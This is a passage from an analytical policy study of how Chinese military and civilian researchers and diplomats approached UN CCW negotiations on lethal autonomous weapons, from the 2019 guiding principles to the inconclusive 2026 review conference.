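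The phrase "beyond all human control" also needs a more precise definition. A person launches almost every weapon, so if launching counts as control, the ban covers almost nothing. If control means that somebody must be able to intervene after the launch, the ban covers some weapons that armies already have. Zhu and Long report that Scharre classes the Harpy, an Israeli drone, as fully autonomous. It searches an area for enemy radars and dives into them without an operator's approval. China bought Harpys in the 1990s, so Chinese officers would have an immediate interest in how the protocol defined control.

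On the stricter reading, Long and Xu's ban would go further than China's official one. The five features do not cover the Harpy or other loitering munitions, but a ban on weapons that nobody can control after launch would include the Harpy.

There are good reasons to be stricter about weapons aimed at people. A radar can be identified by its signal, while even trained soldiers have trouble telling fighters from civilians in a town. Zhu and Long also note that robots cannot recognise a fake surrender or a fake injury, because doing so requires understanding human intentions. But a weapon that attacks tanks also kills their crews, and one that attacks trucks may hit a civilian driver. Treating weapons aimed at people and weapons aimed at equipment differently would therefore reduce the danger to civilians but not remove it.

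China's 2022 working paper contains similar ideas. In it, China asked the expert group to distinguish weapons aimed at equipment from weapons aimed at people, though it did not propose stricter rules for either. China also warned that general prohibitions might "undermine the legitimate defense capabilities of countries", and its plan to prohibit "unacceptable" weapons while regulating the rest resembles a selective ban. Officials may have taken this idea from Long and Xu, but other states were considering similar two-part schemes, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

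Nuclear weapons seem a sensible place to start. Only nine states have them, and their leaders have an obvious interest in making launch decisions themselves, since a mistaken launch could destroy their own country. But the CCW covers conventional weapons, so negotiators would probably need another forum for this part of the plan. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political commitment rather than a treaty, but it suggests that Long and Xu had picked a subject on which rivals could agree.

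### Do the proposals fit together?

Long and Xu praise the broad definition of autonomous weapons used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), but advise China to keep a narrow one. These positions can be compatible, because the definition used to decide which weapons to discuss need not be the one used to decide which to forbid. The ICRC valued its broad definition as a way to examine existing weapons, which is different from proposing to ban them all. Long and Xu could likewise want a broad definition for study and regulation and a narrow one for prohibition. Their stricter treatment of weapons aimed at people requires something like this, because it would have to cover weapons that the selective ban leaves lawful.

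But China was using its narrow definition for both purposes in 2018. Long and Xu's position works only if China stops doing that, as it partly did in 2022, when it left the general definition open for discussion.

Long and Xu also list only three of the five official features. In a treaty, the shorter list would widen the ban, and they may have intended that. But they advise China to keep its definition narrow, so it seems more likely that they were abbreviating the official list than revising it.

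The passages on development are harder to reconcile. In one, Long and Xu would ban the development of fully autonomous weapons. Later they urge a ban on using them that would not cover the underlying technology. A ban on development could also exempt that technology. The 1993 convention on chemical weapons forbids states to develop them but lets industry work with toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes. A treaty could similarly outlaw building a drone that hunts people without supervision, but allow work on image recognition and navigation software.

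But a ban only on use would also allow armies to develop the finished weapon, which the other passage would forbid. The two passages could describe stages, with a ban on use first and one on development later, or an ideal and a fallback. They conflict as descriptions of a single treaty, and the use-only version matches China's position in 2018.

### Preparing for the talks to fail

Long and Xu also advise China to develop military AI while it negotiates, in case the talks fail. This is understandable given the obstacles they describe. If China held back and other powers refused a treaty, or signed one and cheated, China would be at a disadvantage, and the cheating would be hard to prove. Past successful bans led by military powers suggest that a country with advanced weapons may also have more influence over the rules.

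The advice is compatible with a ban on use. It is compatible with a ban on development only if China's preparations stop short of fully autonomous weapons, and other governments would have no good way to check that they did. Zhu and Long report Scharre's view that the greatest danger of an arms race in autonomous weapons is that each state builds them for fear that another will do so first. American or Indian planners would worry about China's preparations just as Long and Xu worry about theirs, and could justify their own programmes in the same way. China could lessen the problem by confining its preparations to weapons that an operator can call off. These would still provide much of the speed and labour savings of full autonomy, but could not keep fighting after the enemy had jammed the link.

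## How did civilian researchers in China see the problem, and what did the 2019 guiding principles settle?

Civilian specialists in China shared many of their NUDT colleagues' worries, but in 2019 they wrote less about the Geneva talks. They were more interested in what China and the United States could agree on between themselves, and in who would be responsible for a machine's mistakes. No study of the expert group by CIIS, the foreign ministry's think tank, has been found for these years, in its journal or elsewhere.

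### Fu Ying and the dialogue with Brookings

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, chaired CISS and wrote its first report of 2019, on AI and international relations. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019) quotes the report several times. Fu expected a lead in AI to quickly become an overwhelming battlefield advantage, but thought it still very uncertain how much AI would change war and in what form. She warned that governments that responded without fully understanding the change might end up with "a new Maginot line", a reference to the French forts that the German army went around in 1940.

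Fu also wanted the discussion to stick to AI that already exists. That advice would have counted against China's own definition of LAWS in Geneva, because the definition described weapons that nobody had built.

In November 2019 Fu spoke about AI at a forum in Beijing, alongside Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt. Fu discussed whether China and the United States would cooperate at all, and did not mention autonomous weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had gone through many crises before they accepted some restraint, and Fu asked whether the world needed a bigger crisis this time.

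By then an unofficial channel was open. CISS dates the first round of its AI security dialogue with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, to 23 October 2019 in Beijing. In such "track two" meetings, as diplomats call them, people outside government discuss matters that their governments are not discussing, or not discussing well. The second round was in Munich in February 2020 and the third was online that October. The participants kept the content confidential until December 2020, when the leaders of the two teams published a pair of essays, Fu and Allen (2020), *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, was president of Brookings.

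The teams discussed whether some targets or regions should be off limits to AI weapons, how human oversight could prevent unintended escalation, and what part the two countries should play in making international norms. They also considered whether states should agree not to attack each other's training data, since a targeting system that learns from corrupted examples may mistake civilian objects for military ones. The expert group's 2018 principles mention the related danger of false data, but only as a risk for each state to guard against in its own weapons.

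The Chinese team proposed grading weapons by autonomy on five levels: semi-automated, partially, conditionally, highly and fully automated. This is more flexible than the official list of five features, which only separates weapons that have every feature from those that do not, because negotiators could attach stricter rules to each higher level. But a single grade for a whole weapon would hide how much autonomy it has in targeting, which matters most. A cruise missile may navigate entirely by itself to a target that a person chose, while a sentry gun stays where soldiers put it but selects its own targets. The expert group had noted in 2018 that different functions of one weapon can have different degrees of autonomy, so a useful scale would have to grade targeting separately.

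Fu thought that states would struggle to agree on a total ban, and that the militarisation of AI was "all but inevitable". This did not break with official policy, because the ban Fu described would have covered development, and China's government had not supported a ban on development either. Fu's alternative, holding AI weapons to existing international law, was further from official policy, since China's delegation had asked for a new protocol. At Tsinghua that December, Fu also called for an inclusive international committee to work out norms, according to the South China Morning Post. The idea resembled the specialist panel that Xu and Ge had proposed in 2018.

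Both teams agreed that AI weapons should comply with international law and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". Either government could easily have accepted that wording, since American diplomats preferred "appropriate" because it sets no fixed standard, and China had rejected "meaningful" as too vague. Allen stressed that the shared points were the experts' own and not necessarily their governments'. The dialogue continued after 2020, and Sisson wrote *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* with members of both delegations.

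### Who answers for the weapon?

In May 2019, the ICRC's blog had published a more precise legal argument, *Legal regulation of AI weapons under international humanitarian law: A Chinese perspective*. The post came out of a workshop at Harvard Law School, and the ICRC does not treat posts on its blog as its own policy.

The post starts from the premise that people design, program and use AI weapons, so people must answer for them. A machine is not a combatant, and nobody may use its "error" as an excuse. The post puts the main responsibility on the end users, a view it attributes to many Chinese researchers. If a weapon is fully autonomous, the end users are the people who decided to use it, normally senior commanders and civilian officials. They would face individual criminal responsibility for serious violations, and their state would also be responsible.

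The post bases this on Article 35(1) of Additional Protocol I, under which the parties to a conflict do not have an unlimited right to choose their weapons. That is a weak basis, because the article limits what the parties may use but does not identify which person answers for a violation. War crimes also generally require intent or at least recklessness, so the accountability gap that worried Long and Xu would remain whenever nobody could have foreseen the machine's mistake. State responsibility is better suited to such a case, since a state can owe compensation for unlawful harm by its forces even if no officer committed a crime.

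The post also argues that existing law has few rules for programmers, even though a weapon's conduct depends more on choices they made long before the battle as its autonomy increases. It proposes a new convention with design standards. States would be responsible for the design and programming of highly autonomous weapons, and for making or transferring them in breach of international law. They would also provide designers with legal advisers and set up national transparency mechanisms, with the countries most advanced in AI setting an example.

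These rules would apply years before anyone used a weapon, so they go well beyond the use-only ban that China's delegation had proposed. The post goes further and calls for a total prohibition of highly lethal AI weapons, arguing that machines cannot understand what a life is worth. It concedes that this argument is ethical rather than legal and may not persuade. That is fair, but treaties have often begun with ethical objections, and the post itself lists "the dictates of public conscience" among the legal tests for a new weapon.

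The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association was less definite when it wrote for the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, in July 2019. It called a legal framework for military AI urgent but mostly raised questions. It asked whether a commander should activate a machine because it reacts faster than a person, how anyone can tell whether an attack is imminent, and whether soldiers should treat war robots humanely. It also wanted a definition of autonomous weapons that would explain how autonomy differs among mines, drones and missiles. Such a definition would be more practical than the official one, which excludes nearly all of these weapons.

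One of the association's questions was whether the principles of international humanitarian law would apply to AI weapons at all. That question was already out of date, because the expert group, with China taking part, had affirmed in 2018 that the law applies fully. The Red Cross post calls this "beyond all doubt".

The association was also pessimistic about arms control. It compared military AI to electricity, which no country could be forbidden to use, and thought an agreement to control algorithms unlikely given the current relations between the major powers. The electricity comparison would also rule out a ban on chemical weapons, yet states outlawed those without giving up chemistry. The association's position on speed has a more serious problem. It expected hypersonic missiles and swarms to bring "flash wars", in which machines fighting machines might be the only option, and it is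 hard to see how an army could fight that way and still let humans take over at any time, as the association wanted.

### The eleven principles

While these specialists were asking for a legal framework, the expert group was finishing something more modest. In August 2019 it added one principle, on human-machine interaction, to the ten from the year before, and that November the annual meeting of CCW member states endorsed all eleven. They fall into four subjects:

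- Law: international humanitarian law applies in full. States must determine whether a new weapon would be lawful, as their existing obligations require, and should consider how the technology could help armies obey the law.
- Responsibility: humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Armies must operate the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. The interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use is lawful.
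- Safety: states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation. They should assess and reduce risks during design, testing and deployment.
- Policy: governments should not think of the weapons as if they were human, and their measures should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology. The CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the issue.

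The principle that the group added in 2019 allows human-machine interaction to take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. How much interaction is necessary depends on the weapon and the situation, among other things. The United Nations report on the 2018 sessions explains the stages by listing six points of human involvement: political direction before development, research, testing, deployment, "use and abort", and assessment afterwards.

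This approach covers decisions that a rule about firing would miss, but it also gives governments a great deal of latitude. The principle would not clearly forbid an army from releasing a munition that nobody can recall and pointing to the people who tested it, trained its operators and chose the search area. Even the 2018 report said only that human responsibility "could extend" to intervening in a weapon's operation, where possible or feasible.

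None of the eleven principles is legally binding. The delegations had affirmed the original ten "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so nobody gave up a position by agreeing to them. Some repeat existing legal duties, such as the weapons review required of members of Additional Protocol I. Others only ask governments to "consider" something, such as safeguards against hacking.

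China got several things it wanted from the principles. The protection of peaceful technology matches China's warning in April 2018 against letting prejudged outcomes hold back AI. It covers both progress in such technology and "access to" it, which matters to China because it has to worry about American export controls. The principles also confirm the CCW as a suitable forum, which China still calls the most appropriate one, and they leave out "meaningful human control". This doesn't show that China's delegation drafted these passages, since many developing countries also wanted access to civilian technology. The principles reflect other governments' concerns too. For example, the one about using technology to uphold the law reflects the argument of a paper the United States submitted in April 2018 on the humanitarian benefits of the new weapons.

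China had less success with its more distinctive aims. It had wanted to define LAWS first, but the principles contain no definition. In 2018 some delegations considered a working definition essential, while others did not want to delay progress for lack of one. The group set aside self-learning and self-evolution, the subject of China's fifth feature, for further study. The principles also contain no ban on use and no commitment to negotiate a protocol. Every option that delegations had debated in 2018, from a binding treaty to no new law, was still open.

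### Why the argument moved to human control

Delegates were not close to agreeing on a definition, so they turned to the human role. The fullest Chinese account of that change is the CISS study of the expert group, which Zhu Rongsheng, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Su published in January 2023. They drew on their interviews with delegates and their notes from the group's meetings. Zhu Rongsheng (not to be confused with NUDT's Zhu Qichao) worked at the Qiyuan Laboratory. Qiao-Franco, who also interviewed Chinese delegates with Bode, worked at Radboud University in the Netherlands.

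They attribute this to the vagueness of "human control", which let each side read its own position into the term. Delegates who could not agree on the meaning of "autonomous" could at least discuss what a person should be able to do. The discussion also produced practical proposals. In June 2020 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC suggested limits on the weapon itself, limits on where armies use it, and human supervision.

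However, this vagueness shifted the dispute from which weapons are autonomous to how much control is enough. According to Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues, two coalitions formed around this question. The United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and Japan submitted their first joint paper in June 2021, and with South Korea they proposed voluntary "good practices" in 2022. According to the report, these countries gradually accepted the term "human control", but it also describes their 2021 paper as stressing "human judgement", so the change may have been slight.

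Six developing countries, including Costa Rica and the Philippines, had lost patience with the Non-Aligned Movement. By December 2022 their coalition had thirteen members and wanted a binding treaty against both developing and using autonomous weapons.

The report gives three reasons for the split:

- Countries with advanced defence industries expect to benefit from the weapons, while the others fear falling further behind.
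- Poor countries lack the staff to argue about technical standards. Some sent a single delegate or an intern, and some took advisers from campaign groups. A simple ban is easier to defend than a detailed scheme of control.
- Weaker countries remember serving as testing grounds. The report cites nuclear tests in the South Pacific and Russia's trials of more than 200 weapons in Syria.

The second reason is the most original, and the researchers saw part of the evidence for themselves. But the two interviews cited on these motives date from April 2017, before the expert group had met, so they are better evidence of the attitudes that governments brought to Geneva than of the later change of subject. The division between rich and poor countries is also too simple. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand are wealthy, and all four asked for negotiations on a binding protocol in November 2026.

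China is in neither coalition. The report mentions China's 2021 paper on military AI as one of several signs that major powers favour soft ethical rules, but does not discuss China's proposal for a ban. The omission is striking in a study from a Chinese centre, because China does not fit the theory. It has a large defence industry and plenty of diplomats, yet it had called for a prohibition. The report describes a new protocol as possible but unlikely to impose strict human control.

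### A common text, and still no treaty talks

The move towards control eventually produced a text. In 2023, CCW members told the expert group to formulate "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch chair revised a draft from session to session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and more than 70 did a year later. The group adopted the text in early September 2026, with 128 countries in agreement, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

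*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that the text characterises LAWS as systems that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, and that can cause death. It excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack decide on the specific target and the timing. Under the text, states should limit the types of target, the duration and the area of an operation, and should make it possible to stop the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much.

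This is far broader than China's definition. A loitering munition that picks its own target would count, even if its operator could call it off. States are now expected to provide a way to stop such weapons, whereas China's five features excluded any weapon that could be stopped. Because the group works by consensus, China must at least have chosen not to block the text. That may have been easy, since the text prohibits no new category of weapon. The ICRC complained that the group had only restated general principles of law. It wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The second ban would overlap with China's fifth feature, evolution, and had wide support, but it did not reach the final text.

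On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee called on CCW members to start negotiating. The vote was 163 to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus against. China and eight other countries abstained.

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. Austria and six other countries wanted 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The conference could not adopt its agenda. It ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise that avoided the word "negotiate".

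Under that compromise, the expert group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report in 2028. It will write an instrument based on the September elements and recommend its legal form, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. Switzerland's foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward, while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Both views are defensible. The group must now write the instrument, whereas its previous mandate covered only the elements, but members are no closer to agreeing on whether it should be binding than they were in 2018.

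China wanted agreement on a characterisation of the weapons and on the scope of regulation before any negotiation. The September text characterises the weapons, though not in the way China proposed. The scope is still open, and under the consensus rule any member can block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028.
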